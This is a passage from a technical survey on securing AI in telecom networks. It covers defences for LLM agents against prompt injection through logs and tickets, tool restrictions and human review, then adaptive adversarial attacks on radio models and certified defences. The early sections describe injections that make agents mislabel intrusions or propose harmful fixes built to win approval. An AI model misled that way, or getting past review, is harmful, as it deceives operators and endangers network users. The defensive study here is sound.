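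The AIOpsShield defence removes text supplied by outside users from log records. This works because logs have a regular structure and such text rarely matters to a diagnosis. In its developers' tests, AIOpsShield blocked the attacks without reducing the agent's normal performance. It should suit alarms and counters better than tickets, where a customer's description of the fault may be the most useful evidence.

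### Restrictions outside the model

Least privilege means giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires. This can prevent attackers from tricking an agent into changing a configuration, but the agent can still mislead the people who rely on it. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) considers a model that only reads and summarises security logs. An outsider who gets text into those logs could make the model label an intrusion harmless, which might delay the response. Read access can also expose secrets, as it did in NetInjectBench's topology attacks.

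Software can separate data from commands more strictly than markers in a prompt can. In *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads the user's request and decides where the value of each sensitive tool setting may come from, before the agent sees any outside text. A payment address, for example, might have to come from the request. Ordinary code then records the source of everything the agent reads and blocks any tool call that would change something using a value from the wrong source.

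On AgentDyn, a benchmark for general-purpose agents, ROPE cut the success rate of attacks on a GPT-4o-mini agent from 49.6% to 0.3%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 46.7% of tasks with no defence, 36.7% with ROPE, and between 6.7% and 18.3% with three comparable defences. Ma and colleagues also optimised attacks against ROPE while it was running and found them largely ineffective.

In a network, if the rule accepts any device name from the operator's inventory, an injection could still direct the agent to the wrong base station, because that station's name is also in the inventory. ROPE also does not cover attacks that mislead the user through the agent's written answer.

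A policy check looks at the whole action. Bilal and colleagues propose allowing action a only if

Π(a) = 1 and I(x ⊕ a) = 1 and Integrity(E) = 1

Here Π is the operator's policy, x is the network's current state, x ⊕ a is its state after the change, and E is the evidence the agent used. The second condition might require that every hospital stays connected. The third requires the evidence to have a known source and to be consistent, for instance across logs and traffic counters. A harmful action that breaks no written rule would still pass, and so might a change that causes a temporary routing loop before the network reaches a safe state.

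Fixed rules also handle context poorly. Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, note that a rule can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved service but not from sending too much information to an approved one. They propose a gateway that also uses context to decide whether to allow, redact or deny each request, or ask a person. If a language model judges the context, however, an attacker may be able to mislead that model too.

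Human approval can catch actions that no rule anticipated, if the reviewer has the time and information to judge them. Pasquini and colleagues designed their harmful fixes to resemble common, valid ones, so that a person might approve them. Bilal and colleagues note that tired reviewers can start approving requests routinely. They found no long-term study focused on how well people supervise these agents. They recommend showing the reviewer the scope of the change, any failed checks and the conditions for undoing it.

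Reversible changes limit the damage when other defences fail. The operator applies a change to one device, watches its performance and restores the old settings if something goes wrong. Restoring the settings cannot undo a dropped emergency call or a leaked network map. A bad change can also cut off the connection that engineers would use to reverse it, so the device should restore its old settings automatically unless someone confirms the new ones in time.

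### Whether agents should coordinate mobile networks

Gajjar and Shah (2026), in *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN*, argue that today's specialised models work against each other. One application saves power while another maximises throughput, and neither can interpret a supplier's manual or an engineer's goal. Gajjar and Shah propose using language models in both O-RAN controllers to direct the specialised models, which would still make the millisecond decisions.

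Critics object that language models are slow and sometimes make things up, and that sending network data to an outside provider is risky. Gajjar and Shah answer that larger models would handle only decisions that can take more than a second, while small ones would run in the faster controller. Software would check every proposal the models make against formal rules and test it on a simulated copy of the network. Operators would run the models on their own computers.

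The paper is mostly a proposal. Its experiment measures how much text an agent processes while checking test logs. A telecom-specific protocol reduced that amount by about 81% compared with a general one, but the experiment did not measure safety. The paper also warns that a protocol connecting different parts of the network could let an injection spread between them. It concludes that agents will remain too vulnerable for real deployment without provable limits on what they can do.

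*6G Needs Agents* (2026) also favours agents, but calls for strictly separating the model's reasoning from the authority to act. The two sides therefore disagree less about security than their titles suggest.

They differ more on how much the existing evidence supports. Bilal and colleagues find the evidence fairly strong for agents that retrieve information and diagnose faults, but much weaker for agents that change configurations. In *Secure Agentic AI and Multimodal Intelligence in 6G Communication Systems*, Gaba, Motwani and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that direct evidence from 6G is limited and that they extrapolate some attack scenarios from research on other agents. In *A Survey of Security, Privacy, and Ethics of Large Language Models*, Bose and Adyapak (2026), both at Ericsson, recommend checking every action before an agent calls a tool, but report that telecom companies do not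 yet consistently use protections such as adversarial testing.

Much of the argument for using agents is that they can read logs, manuals and requests that specialised models cannot use. That is a good reason to let an agent investigate faults and propose changes. Letting it apply those changes without an engineer's approval needs a separate justification, such as faults that would do too much damage in the minutes that approval takes.

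## How to test a defence against an attacker who knows it

Shayoni and colleagues did not adapt their injected texts to each defence. Many tests of radio and traffic models also use attacks that were not adapted to the defence, because the attacks existed before it.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defender has completely specified the defence, using knowledge of that defence and limited only by the threat model. If the defender then changes anything, the attacker may start again. In symbols, the attacker solves

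maximise E[ J(F(x, d, c)) ] over d in S

F is the complete defended system, including any filter, random step, decoder or alarm. J is the harm, such as a wrong label that raises no alarm. The attacker sends d, chosen from the set S that the threat model allows. The average is over c, which is everything the attacker cannot control, such as noise and the defence's random choices.

Three other tests are easy to mistake for this one.

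| Test | Where the perturbation comes from | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| White-box attack on the undefended model | The original model, with full knowledge of its weights | Perturbations that get past the defence |
| Replay | A file of perturbations that worked on an earlier version | New weaknesses of the changed model |
| Strong standard attack | The defended model, with a ready-made loss and search | Weaknesses that the standard loss or search cannot find |
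| Adaptive attack | The complete defended system, with a loss and search chosen for it | Attacks that the tester did not think of |

Replay overstated the benefit of retraining the CSI feedback network of Zhai and colleagues, for example.

The standard attack is AutoAttack, a suite with fixed settings and automatic checks that each search has converged. It combines two versions of PGD, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients (*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, 2026). This variety makes it a good first test. However, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) found that AutoAttack only partially succeeded against two defences that hand-designed attacks broke completely. It also cannot be applied directly to many defences that detect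 adversarial inputs, because its losses do not include the detector.

### Why a failed attack proves little

A model is robust on an input if no allowed perturbation changes its answer. An attack tries only some of those perturbations, so

true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under any one attack

A failed attack does not prove that a defence is robust, because the search may have missed a harmful perturbation.

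Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen published image and speech defences. Nearly all had come with an adaptive test, and the new attacks circumvented every one. One defence trained several networks to disagree about the wrong labels, and its designers reported 48% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues kept the defence as it was and improved the search:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
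|---|---|
| Original test, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three random starts | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several repeats of that attack | 0% |

Another defence gave each label its own detector, which could reject an input. Its designers tested it with an adaptive attack that tried to raise the scores of all the wrong labels' detectors, but an attacker needs to fool only the detector for the label that the classifier outputs. Targeting that detector alone cut accuracy from 30% to 11%. An adaptive attack can therefore still be weak if it optimises the wrong objective.

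Tramèr and colleagues also point out that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it, so surviving the attacks that broke earlier defences is only a basic check. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) blame the difficulty of testing for many of the defences that other researchers quickly refuted.

### When gradients stop helping the attacker

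Suppose a filter rounds every input to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to an input of 0.12 leaves the output at 0.1, so the gradient is zero and PGD cannot use it to choose a perturbation. But changing the input to 0.16 moves the output to 0.2, so the filter has masked the gradient without removing the harmful perturbations.

Athalye and colleagues describe three causes of gradient masking and how an attacker can get around each. Rounding and unstable arithmetic produce missing or wrong gradients, so the attacker runs the real system forwards but replaces that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For the rounding filter, the approximation can be "output equals input". Random defences give a different gradient each time, so the attacker averages over many draws. Long chains of computation can make gradients vanish or explode, so the attacker rewrites the problem to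 avoid differentiating through the chain.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that were said to resist white-box attackers. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. The researchers' new attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partially.

Masking can also spoil a defence that would otherwise work. One of the seven defences combined adversarial training with an encoding that turned each pixel into a string of zeros and ones. Its designers reported 80% accuracy under attack, but the new attack reduced it to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept about 50%. The encoding probably weakened the attack that generated the training examples, so the model never learned to resist strong attacks.

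### Neural receivers that looked robust

*On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker, 2026) shows how the error-correcting decoder that follows a neural receiver can make the receiver look much harder to attack than it is.

They simulated a 5G phone sending QPSK symbols to a base station with two antennas. Each block carries 1,392 message bits, which a low-density parity-check (LDPC) code expands to 2,784 coded bits. For each coded bit, the neural receiver computes a log-likelihood ratio (LLR), a number whose sign gives the estimated bit value and whose size shows how reliable that estimate is. The decoder then runs ten rounds of checks, in which reliable bits help correct unreliable ones.

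Saini and colleagues tested two receivers, Sionna's NeuralReceiver with 4.86 million parameters and a smaller version of DeepRx with 0.64 million. They ran 100 steps of PGD with each of three loss functions.

The *end-to-end loss* is the obvious choice, because it measures errors in the final message:

L_E2E = −(1/k)·Σ [ bⱼ·log σ(ℓⱼ) + (1 − bⱼ)·log(1 − σ(ℓⱼ)) ]

Here bⱼ is the true message bit, ℓⱼ is its LLR after the tenth round, k is 1,392 and σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)).

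The *every-round loss* applies the same formula to all 2,784 coded bits after each round and adds up the ten results:

L_BP = L⁽¹⁾ + L⁽²⁾ + … + L⁽¹⁰⁾

The *pre-decoder loss* ignores the decoder and attacks its input:

L_LLR = (1/n)·Σ max(0, m − sⱼ·ℓⱼ)

In this formula, ℓⱼ is the LLR before decoding, sⱼ is +1 or −1 depending on the true coded bit, n is 2,784 and m is 2. A bit adds to the attacker's gradient only if its LLR has the wrong sign or is too small in magnitude.

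With the end-to-end loss, PGD did no better than a single gradient step, and neither did noticeably better than Gaussian interference of equal power. At a PSR of −8 dB or less, none of the three changed the block error rate. A tester who ran only these attacks might have concluded that the receivers were robust.

The gradients suggested otherwise. Before any perturbation, the length of the end-to-end gradient was about 10⁻⁷ for NeuralReceiver and 10⁻⁹ for DeepRx, while that of the pre-decoder gradient was about 10⁻³ for both. In NeuralReceiver, the gradient of a single round's loss fell from 10⁻³ in round one to 10⁻⁷ by round five. PGD rescales every gradient to the same length, so small size alone is not a problem, but rounding errors or a few unrepresentative bits may determine the direction of gradients this small.

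The other two losses increased block errors by one to four orders of magnitude at equal power. The table gives block error rates on the channel for which Saini and colleagues computed the perturbation, and on channels not used to compute it.

| Receiver | Loss | Same channel | New channels, −12 dB | New channels, −4 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralReceiver | Every-round | About 1 | 0.00014 | 0.77 |
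| NeuralReceiver | Pre-decoder | About 1 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| DeepRx | Every-round | About 1 | 0.000014 | 0.54 |
| DeepRx | Pre-decoder | About 1 | 0.030 | 0.72 |

The pre-decoder attack probably works on new channels because it concentrates on the pilots, whose positions stay the same. The attacker did not know those positions, so the optimisation must have found them.

The error rates differ by four orders of magnitude, but the difference in power is much smaller. The pre-decoder attack needed a PSR of −10 dB to make NeuralReceiver lose half its blocks, while Gaussian interference needed −1.5 dB. This 8.5 dB advantage is close to the 8 dB that Flowers and colleagues measured on a modulation classifier. The error rates differ so much because a good code fails abruptly once interference passes a certain level.

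### What suppressed the gradient

Saini and colleagues blame the operation that combines two LLRs in each check:

ℓₐ ⊞ ℓ_b = 2·tanh⁻¹( tanh(ℓₐ/2)·tanh(ℓ_b/2) )

Confident bits can still pass on most of their gradient, even though the tanh function is almost flat for large inputs. If the two LLRs are 5 and 10, the result changes by 99% of a small change to the weaker one, but by only 0.7% of a small change to the stronger one.

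The loss may explain the rest. For a correct bit with an LLR of size ℓ, the gradient of the end-to-end formula shrinks roughly as e^(−ℓ). If decoding raised a typical LLR from 7 to 16, this alone would shrink the gradient by a factor of about 8,000. Tramèr and colleagues saw the same effect in confident image classifiers, where the gradient of this kind of loss was often 10⁻⁵ or smaller. The gradient of a margin loss varied much less. Applying a margin loss to the decoder's final output would show how much of the masking comes from the decoder. An attacker can get around the masking whether the loss or the decoder causes it.

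The block error curves are also weaker evidence of masking than the gradients, because they were measured on new channels. The every-round attack did badly on new channels at −12 dB, even though it destroyed nearly every block on its own channel. The end-to-end attack could likewise have found perturbations that worked on its own channel but did not work on new ones.

The study does not show that anyone could carry out the attack by radio. Saini and colleagues added the perturbation directly at the base station's two antennas, with perfect timing and frequency, and freely chose 3,584 complex values, half for each antenna. A jammer with one antenna could choose only 1,792, because its channels to the two antennas would fix how the signal at one relates to the signal at the other. The same-channel attacker also knew the exact noise and message in advance.

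### Warning signs and their limits

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of gradient masking:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- An attack with no limit on size still fails on some inputs.
- Random search finds harmful perturbations where gradients find none.
- A larger budget does not help the attacker.

Against the neural receivers, 100 attack steps worked no better than one step or random noise, which was suspicious. But two of the signs were absent, since a larger attack budget did help and nearly every block failed at 0 dB.

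Popovic, Paudel and colleagues warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that a defence can pass all five checks even when its apparent robustness comes from gradient masking. Researchers still use the checklist as a test to pass, as in *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025).

Gradient masking can also occur in undefended models. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports gradients of exactly zero in ordinary networks trained on voting data, because the networks were so confident that numerical rounding reduced the gradients to zero. The attack worked again with a modified loss function. A network operator could easily mistake such a model for a naturally robust one.

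### A generator that adapts to pilot measurements

If an attacker keeps sending the same universal perturbation, the receiver can estimate it by subtracting the known pilots from the received signal and averaging the remainder. It can then subtract this estimate from later signals. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems* (Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack designed to survive this defence. The attack uses a trained generator to turn a random number z into a new universal perturbation G(z) for each transmission.

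Training limited the power of the generator's perturbations and required them to work after a random phase rotation, because the attacker was not synchronised with the transmitter. It also rewarded the generator when a second network misclassified its output as Gaussian noise, and when successive perturbations differed from each other.

The last reward countered pilot averaging. Without it, a defender could remove much of the attack on an autoencoder by averaging 10,000 pilots, at a PSR of −6 dB measured at the receiver. Averaging did not help once the attacker used this reward.

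Bahramali and colleagues also tried a defender who knew the generator's design and trained her own copy on the same data. Subtracting the copy's output made the errors worse. This is what one would expect if the two perturbations are unrelated, because the remainder then has their combined power:

‖δ − δ′‖² ≈ ‖δ‖² + ‖δ′‖²

A defender with the attacker's exact generator removed the attack's effect. This is surprising, because having the generator would not tell her the random number z. Either the perturbations resembled each other more than intended, or the test also gave her z.

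A single universal perturbation lowered a modulation classifier's accuracy only from 69% to 67% once the defender subtracted her estimate of it. The generator lowered accuracy to 23%, even when a defender who knew its design used subtraction. Without a defence, an attacker who had to build the generator on a substitute model did only slightly worse than one with full knowledge.

The claim that the perturbations are undetectable had a weaker test, because the detector had a single hidden layer of 50 units. Its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.61 when the attack stayed almost as damaging, and to 0.53, close to the 0.5 that amounts to guessing, when the attack was much weaker. A defender could train a larger detector on the finished generator's output.

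The defender also tried adversarial training with perturbations from her own generator. Bahramali and colleagues do not describe retraining the attacker's generator against the resulting model. The attack still raised the autoencoder's block error rate by four orders of magnitude, so the defence failed even without that step. The omission matters more for the single universal perturbation, which mostly failed against the retrained model but might have done better if updated against it.

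### A test procedure for networks

These studies suggest the following procedure for a learned model in a network:

1. Fix the defence and the threat model, including where along the link the PSR applies.
2. Attack the whole pipeline, from the attacker's transmitter to the final decision. For a CSI report, that includes rounding to a few levels, which needs a smooth substitute in the gradient. If the gradient still disappears, aim at an earlier point, such as the decoder's input, but measure the damage at the end.
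3. Average each gradient over many channels, noise samples and random choices by the defence. Then measure the damage on new ones.
4. Add steps and random starts until the result stops changing.
5. Try searches that use no gradients, and perturbations from surrogate models. Transferred attacks are a weak test on their own, since Tramèr and colleagues find that even the best typically succeed less than half of the time.
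6. Compute the attack again after every round of training or change to the defence.
7. Search only among signals or packets that the attacker could really send. An unrestricted search is still useful, but report it separately as an estimate of the worst case.
8. Send random noise with the same power through the same attacker's channel. If the attacker can aim a beam, aim the noise too.

When a defence is tested with several attacks, Athalye and colleagues recommend counting an input as broken if any of the attacks breaks it. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on 40 of 100 signals and another fools it on 30 of the others. Accuracy is 60% under the first attack and 70% under the second, but only 30% when the results are combined.

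The lower figure applies to an attacker who can choose a perturbation for each input, such as a malicious xApp with time to alter a stored spectrogram. The fair figure is 60% for a jammer that must commit to one attack because it has to transmit before it knows the signal.

Measuring a low error rate also takes a long test. Saini and colleagues simulated each point until 200 blocks had failed or they had sent 2.048 million blocks. The lowest rate in the table above is therefore based on about 28 failures, which is enough to show that the rate is tiny but not to compare it closely with another tiny rate.

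### Whether the attacker would know so much

In many networks, an operator could fairly object that no real attacker knows the model's weights, the channel and the details of the defence. Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender may keep some things secret, but say that a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the model's architecture and training method and submit queries. A monitoring station or an intrusion detector may not answer queries, so this minimum gives some attackers more access than they would really have.

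They also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing power. In a network, rejecting them is right for universal perturbations, but an attacker who must compute a new perturbation for each signal has a real deadline.

The better response to the objection is to measure separately how much protection secrecy adds. The tester first gives the attacker full knowledge and access, then withholds the model's weights, knowledge of the channel or the ability to query the model, one at a time, and designs a new attack for each case. The drop in attack success shows how much protection each secret adds, and so how much the operator would lose if it leaked.

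Each case needs its own adaptive attack, as the results for NeuralReceiver at −12 dB show. Hiding the channel from the attacker cut block errors from nearly 100% to 0.014% when the attack used the every-round loss, but only to 23% when it used the pre-decoder loss. Most of the apparent protection in the first test therefore came from using the wrong attack.

Some secrets are also easier to replace than others. A defence can draw new random numbers for every input, and Athalye and colleagues assume that even a white-box attacker knows only the distribution of those numbers. Model weights stored in millions of phones are much harder to replace after a leak.

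## Training models to resist perturbations, and certified guarantees

Adversarial training makes the attack part of the training process. Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters θ to lower its average loss on clean examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced each clean example with the worst perturbed version of it:

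minimise over θ: average of [ maximum of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε ]

The inner maximization is the evasion attack, and the outer minimization trains the model against it. If the maximum loss on an example is low enough, no perturbation within the budget can fool the model on that example. Computing this maximum exactly is infeasible for a large network, so training approximates it with an attack such as PGD.

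### One round of training

Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2021), in *SafeAMC*, applied the method to modulation classifiers. A round on one QPSK signal x goes as follows:

1. Run seven PGD steps against the current model to find a harmful perturbation δ.
2. Compute the model's loss on x + δ, with QPSK still as the correct label.
3. Hold δ fixed and compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the parameters θ.
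4. Move θ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Discard δ, because the updated model may have a different weak point.

The seven attack steps and the update each need a gradient, so training takes about eight times as much computation as usual. The finished model runs as fast as an ordinary one.

A linear model shows why adversarial training tends to lower clean accuracy. An attacker who can change every input by ε lowers the correct label's lead by ε·Σ|wᵢ|. Suppose one input averages +a for QPSK and −a for 16-QAM. A weight w on this input adds a·|w| to the average lead, but an attack subtracts ε·|w|, so if a is smaller than ε, adversarial training pushes the weight towards zero. The model then loses the information in weak inputs like this one, even though a hundred of them together could identify the format reliably when there is no attack.

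### What the resistance depends on

A model's resistance may not extend beyond the perturbation size used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained a model for handwritten digits with ε = 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply just above that limit. The model also has to be large enough, as small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label.

Radio researchers often object that adversarial training works only against the attacks used in training. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026) makes this criticism of most such methods, and Kim and colleagues say the receiver needs to know which attack to expect. Mądry and colleagues, however, found that PGD reached similar losses when started from 100,000 random points around individual images. They therefore conjectured that a model trained to resist PGD would resist any gradient-based attack with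 the same budget.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because much depends on how well the attack used in training searches for harmful perturbations. In the same experiments, models trained with the one-step fast gradient sign method at a large ε had no resistance to PGD, because they had learned to recognise only the narrow set of perturbations that one step produces. PGD can also search badly. With the end-to-end loss, it did little better than random noise against the neural receivers of the previous section, so training on its perturbations would probably have made those receivers little more robust.

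The attacker's channel matters less than one might expect, because a model that resisted every perturbation up to ε at its input would do so whatever path the perturbation took. In practice, however, training covers only the perturbations found during it, and the legitimate signal also passes through a channel, which may differ from those in the training data. Maroto and colleagues added Gaussian noise between the attacker and the receiver but left fading to future work.

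### The price in clean accuracy

Maroto and colleagues tested two networks on RML2018.01a, a dataset with 24 modulation formats, 1,024 samples per signal and signal-to-noise ratios from −20 to 30 dB. The attacks used 20 PGD steps with full knowledge of the trained model, so the perturbations were computed anew for each version of the model. The table gives accuracy by PSR at the classifier's input.

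| Network | Training | No attack | −25 dB | −20 dB | −15 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VT-CNN2 variant | Ordinary | 45.2% | 9.9% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| VT-CNN2 variant | Adversarial, −20 dB | 37.2% | 29.2% | 25.1% | 13.7% |
| VT-CNN2 variant | Adversarial, −15 dB | 32.4% | 30.4% | 27.8% | 21.4% |
| ResNet | Ordinary | 60.8% | 24.6% | 17.7% | 10.6% |
| ResNet | Adversarial, −20 dB | 36.1% | 34.2% | 32.5% | 28.6% |
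| ResNet | Adversarial, −15 dB | 31.2% | 30.5% | 30.0% | 28.1% |

Accuracy on unattacked signals is low even with ordinary training, partly because the dataset includes very noisy signals. Adversarial training clearly helps under attack, but it lowers ResNet's accuracy on unattacked signals by 25 percentage points. If every mistake matters equally, the ResNet adversarially trained at −20 dB is the better choice only when an attacker perturbs more than about 63% of all signals at −20 dB. For the VT-CNN2 variant, the threshold is about 29%. A station that is rarely attacked might do better with the ordinary ResNet, unless the attacked signals are the ones it most needs to identify.

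Training with stronger perturbations did not always make the model more robust. The ResNet trained at −15 dB resisted −15 dB attacks slightly less well than the one trained at −20 dB, which Maroto and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

In a separate test on RML2016.10a, the adversarially trained model could no longer distinguish 16-QAM from 64-QAM. Maroto and colleagues suspect that a −20 dB perturbation is strong enough to change the modulation format. The geometry supports this, because moving noise-free 16-QAM points onto the nearest 64-QAM points takes a perturbation of about −14 dB, and one of −20 dB covers half that distance. A 64-QAM signal can be moved about as far towards 16-QAM, so the two can nearly meet halfway, where no classifier could label both correctly. Maroto and colleagues suggest that the perturbation budget should depend on the format, which seems sensible.

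This was a fair test of the defence, because adversarial training adds no filter or random step for an attacker to get around. A longer search might still lower the figures somewhat. For example, the digit model of Mądry and colleagues was 93.2% accurate against PGD with 40 steps and one start, but 89.3% accurate against 100 steps and 20 starts.

### Meta-learning against unfamiliar perturbations

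Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*, tried to extend this resistance to new perturbations and radio conditions. They used meta-learning, which looks for starting parameters from which a model can adapt to a new task in a few steps. Each training task pairs one of five attacks with one of eleven substitute networks on which the attacker computes the perturbations. The attacks are the fast gradient sign method, PGD, PGD with momentum, Carlini–Wagner and a universal perturbation.

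The model adapts to one part of a task's signals, called the support set:

θ′ = θ − α·∇L_support(θ)

Training then adjusts the starting parameters θ to reduce the adapted model's loss on the rest, called the query set:

θ ← θ − β·∇L_query(θ′)

Here α and β are the step sizes. Owfi and colleagues trained on RML2016.10a and tested on the harder RML2018.01a, using seven formats that appear in both. Before some tests, they adapted the model to the new dataset with 5 or 10 labelled signals per format and many unlabelled ones. During this step, they trained a second network to identify which dataset a signal came from, and trained the classifier to learn features that make this difficult.

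The table gives error rates under attack. Random guessing among seven formats would give 85.7%.

| Training before deployment | No adaptation | 5 labelled signals per format | 10 labelled signals per format |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 81.2% | 77.1% |
| Clean signals | 79.6% | 62.4% | 56.1% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 66.0% | 55.8% | 52.0% |
| Meta-learning | 53.6% | 46.5% | 39.1% |

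Meta-learning did best in every column. It reached roughly the same accuracy with 5 labelled signals per format and 0.46 seconds of adaptation as ordinary adversarial training did with 15 signals and 1.75 seconds. Its training before deployment took longer, at 610 seconds compared with 420.

The attacks were "unseen" only in a limited sense. Owfi and colleagues trained on 50 of the 55 pairs of attack and substitute network and tested on the other five. Each attack appears in eleven pairs, so all five attack methods must have been in the training set. Only the pairings and the substitute networks, which were retrained on the new dataset, were new.

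More importantly, Owfi and colleagues did not regenerate the attacks against the final model. All their perturbations came from substitute networks, which can make a defence look far stronger than it is. Mądry and colleagues used seven-step PGD to attack an adversarially trained image classifier. Its accuracy was 86.0% when the perturbations came from an ordinarily trained copy and 50.0% when they came from the classifier itself. According to Mądry and colleagues, training on other networks' perturbations, as Owfi and colleagues did, is also a poor defence against an attacker with full knowledge of the model.

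The error rates are also hard to interpret without the perturbation power or the same models' results on clean signals from the new dataset. Some of the improvement may come from faster adaptation to new signals rather than resistance to attack. Getting labels for the adaptation step is also a practical problem. Owfi and colleagues expect them to come from pilot signals, but a station monitoring unknown transmitters has no agreed pilots, and a receiver that has them usually knows the signal format already.

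### Defensive distillation

In defensive distillation, one network learns from another's confidence scores instead of from plain labels. Both networks turn their raw scores Z into probabilities with a temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(Zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ/T)

A high temperature during training, such as T = 20, softens the probabilities. After training, the defender sets T to 1. Training on softer targets was meant to make the network less sensitive to small changes in its input.

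The change of temperature can also mask gradients. If the correct label's raw score is 100 higher than that of the only other label, dividing by T = 20 reduces the lead to 5, which gives a confidence of 99.3%. At T = 1, the other label's probability is about e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so the computer rounds the confidence to exactly 1 and the gradient vanishes. An attacker can recover a useful gradient by dividing all the raw scores by 20. This doesn't change which score is highest, so the model's decisions stay the same, and any perturbation that works on the rescaled model also works on the original.

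Carlini and Wagner reported in 2016 that distillation did not make image classifiers robust. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses raw scores, succeeded against both distilled and ordinary networks. The favourable results for distillation on xApps and other network models are therefore weak evidence of robustness until someone repeats the tests with attacks designed to defeat distillation.

*Maximum Likelihood Distillation for Robust Modulation Classification* (2022) combines adversarial training with a form of distillation that takes its training labels from mathematical models of the modulation formats rather than from another neural network. Each label consists of the probabilities these models assign to the signal, so a noisy signal that could be either 16-QAM or 64-QAM gets a label that gives weight to both. The probabilities assume Gaussian noise, so the method treats a small adversarial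 perturbation as slight extra noise.

### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models in the hope that a perturbation that fools one will not fool the rest. An adaptive attacker can respond by maximising their average loss:

maximise (1/K)·Σ L(fₖ(x + δ), y) over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

where f₁ to f_K are the models. The ensemble helps only if the models have different weaknesses, and models trained on the same data often share them. Even training the members to disagree did not save the image ensemble that Tramèr and colleagues broke.

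### The randomised-smoothing guarantee

Unlike the defences above, randomised smoothing gives a provable guarantee of robustness. It turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. To classify an input, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s in every coordinate to many copies of the input, runs f on each copy and returns the most common label.

Suppose f gives label A to noisy copies of x with probability at least pA, and every other label with probability at most pB. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g returns A for every x + δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

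R = (s/2)·(q(pA) − q(pB))

and q is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ, so q(0.9) = 1.28 because a standard normal variable is below 1.28 with probability 0.9.

The derivation looks for the classifier that a given perturbation δ would hurt most:

1. Let d = ‖δ‖₂/s, the length of the perturbation in units of the noise. Let t be the position of a noisy copy along the direction of δ, measured from x in the same units. Without an attack, t is a standard normal variable. With the attack, its average is d.
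2. The attack makes a point at position t more likely by a factor of exp(d·t − d²/2). This factor grows with t and does not depend on any other direction.
3. Label A therefore loses the most if f gives it to exactly those points with the lowest t. To have probability pA without the attack, this region must be t ≤ q(pA). With the attack, its probability falls to Φ(q(pA) − d).
4. A rival label B gains the most if f gives it to the points with the highest t. By the same reasoning, its probability rises from pB to at most Φ(q(pB) + d).
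5. A still wins if q(pA) − d > q(pB) + d, so d must be less than half of q(pA) − q(pB). Multiplying by s gives R.

Real networks are unlikely to divide their inputs this neatly, but the guarantee covers the worst case, so it holds regardless of f's internal structure. Cohen and colleagues show that it is also the best possible guarantee given only pA and pB, because for any longer perturbation, some classifier with the same pA and pB would change its prediction.

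### What the guarantee is worth to a radio

Take a modulation classifier with 128 I/Q samples, or 256 real inputs, and let pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1. Then

R = (s/2)·(1.28 + 1.28) = 1.28s

The largest certified perturbation has an energy of R² = 1.64s². The smoothing noise has an average energy of 256s², because the receiver adds noise with average energy s² to each of the 256 inputs. The certified perturbation therefore has 1.64/256 = 0.0064 times the energy of the noise, or about 22 dB less.

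To certify resistance at a PSR of −10 dB, the receiver would have to add noise 12 dB stronger than the signal, which would make the signal hard for most classifiers to recognise. At −20 dB, the noise would still be 2 dB stronger than the signal. At −30 dB, it would be 8 dB weaker, which a good classifier can probably tolerate. But the attacks described earlier in the report that seriously degraded modulation classifiers often had a PSR between −20 and −10 dB. In the Wi-Fi sensing tests, the certified lengths were also smaller than the attack perturbations.

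Raising pA narrows the gap only slowly. If 10,000 noisy copies all get the same label, pA is at least 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence. This gives R = 3.2s, which is still 14 dB below the noise. Running the classifier 10,000 times on every 12.8-microsecond input would take nearly 800 million runs per second, so a station could certify only a sample of what it receives.

The derivation also applies to a classifier that adds no noise of its own, provided the receiver noise is Gaussian and the attacker does not know it in advance. If the classifier is right 90% of the time on a given signal, a perturbation 22 dB weaker than the noise cannot make it wrong more than half the time. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, this guarantee covers perturbations up to a PSR of −32 dB.

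### Training with noise, voting and certification

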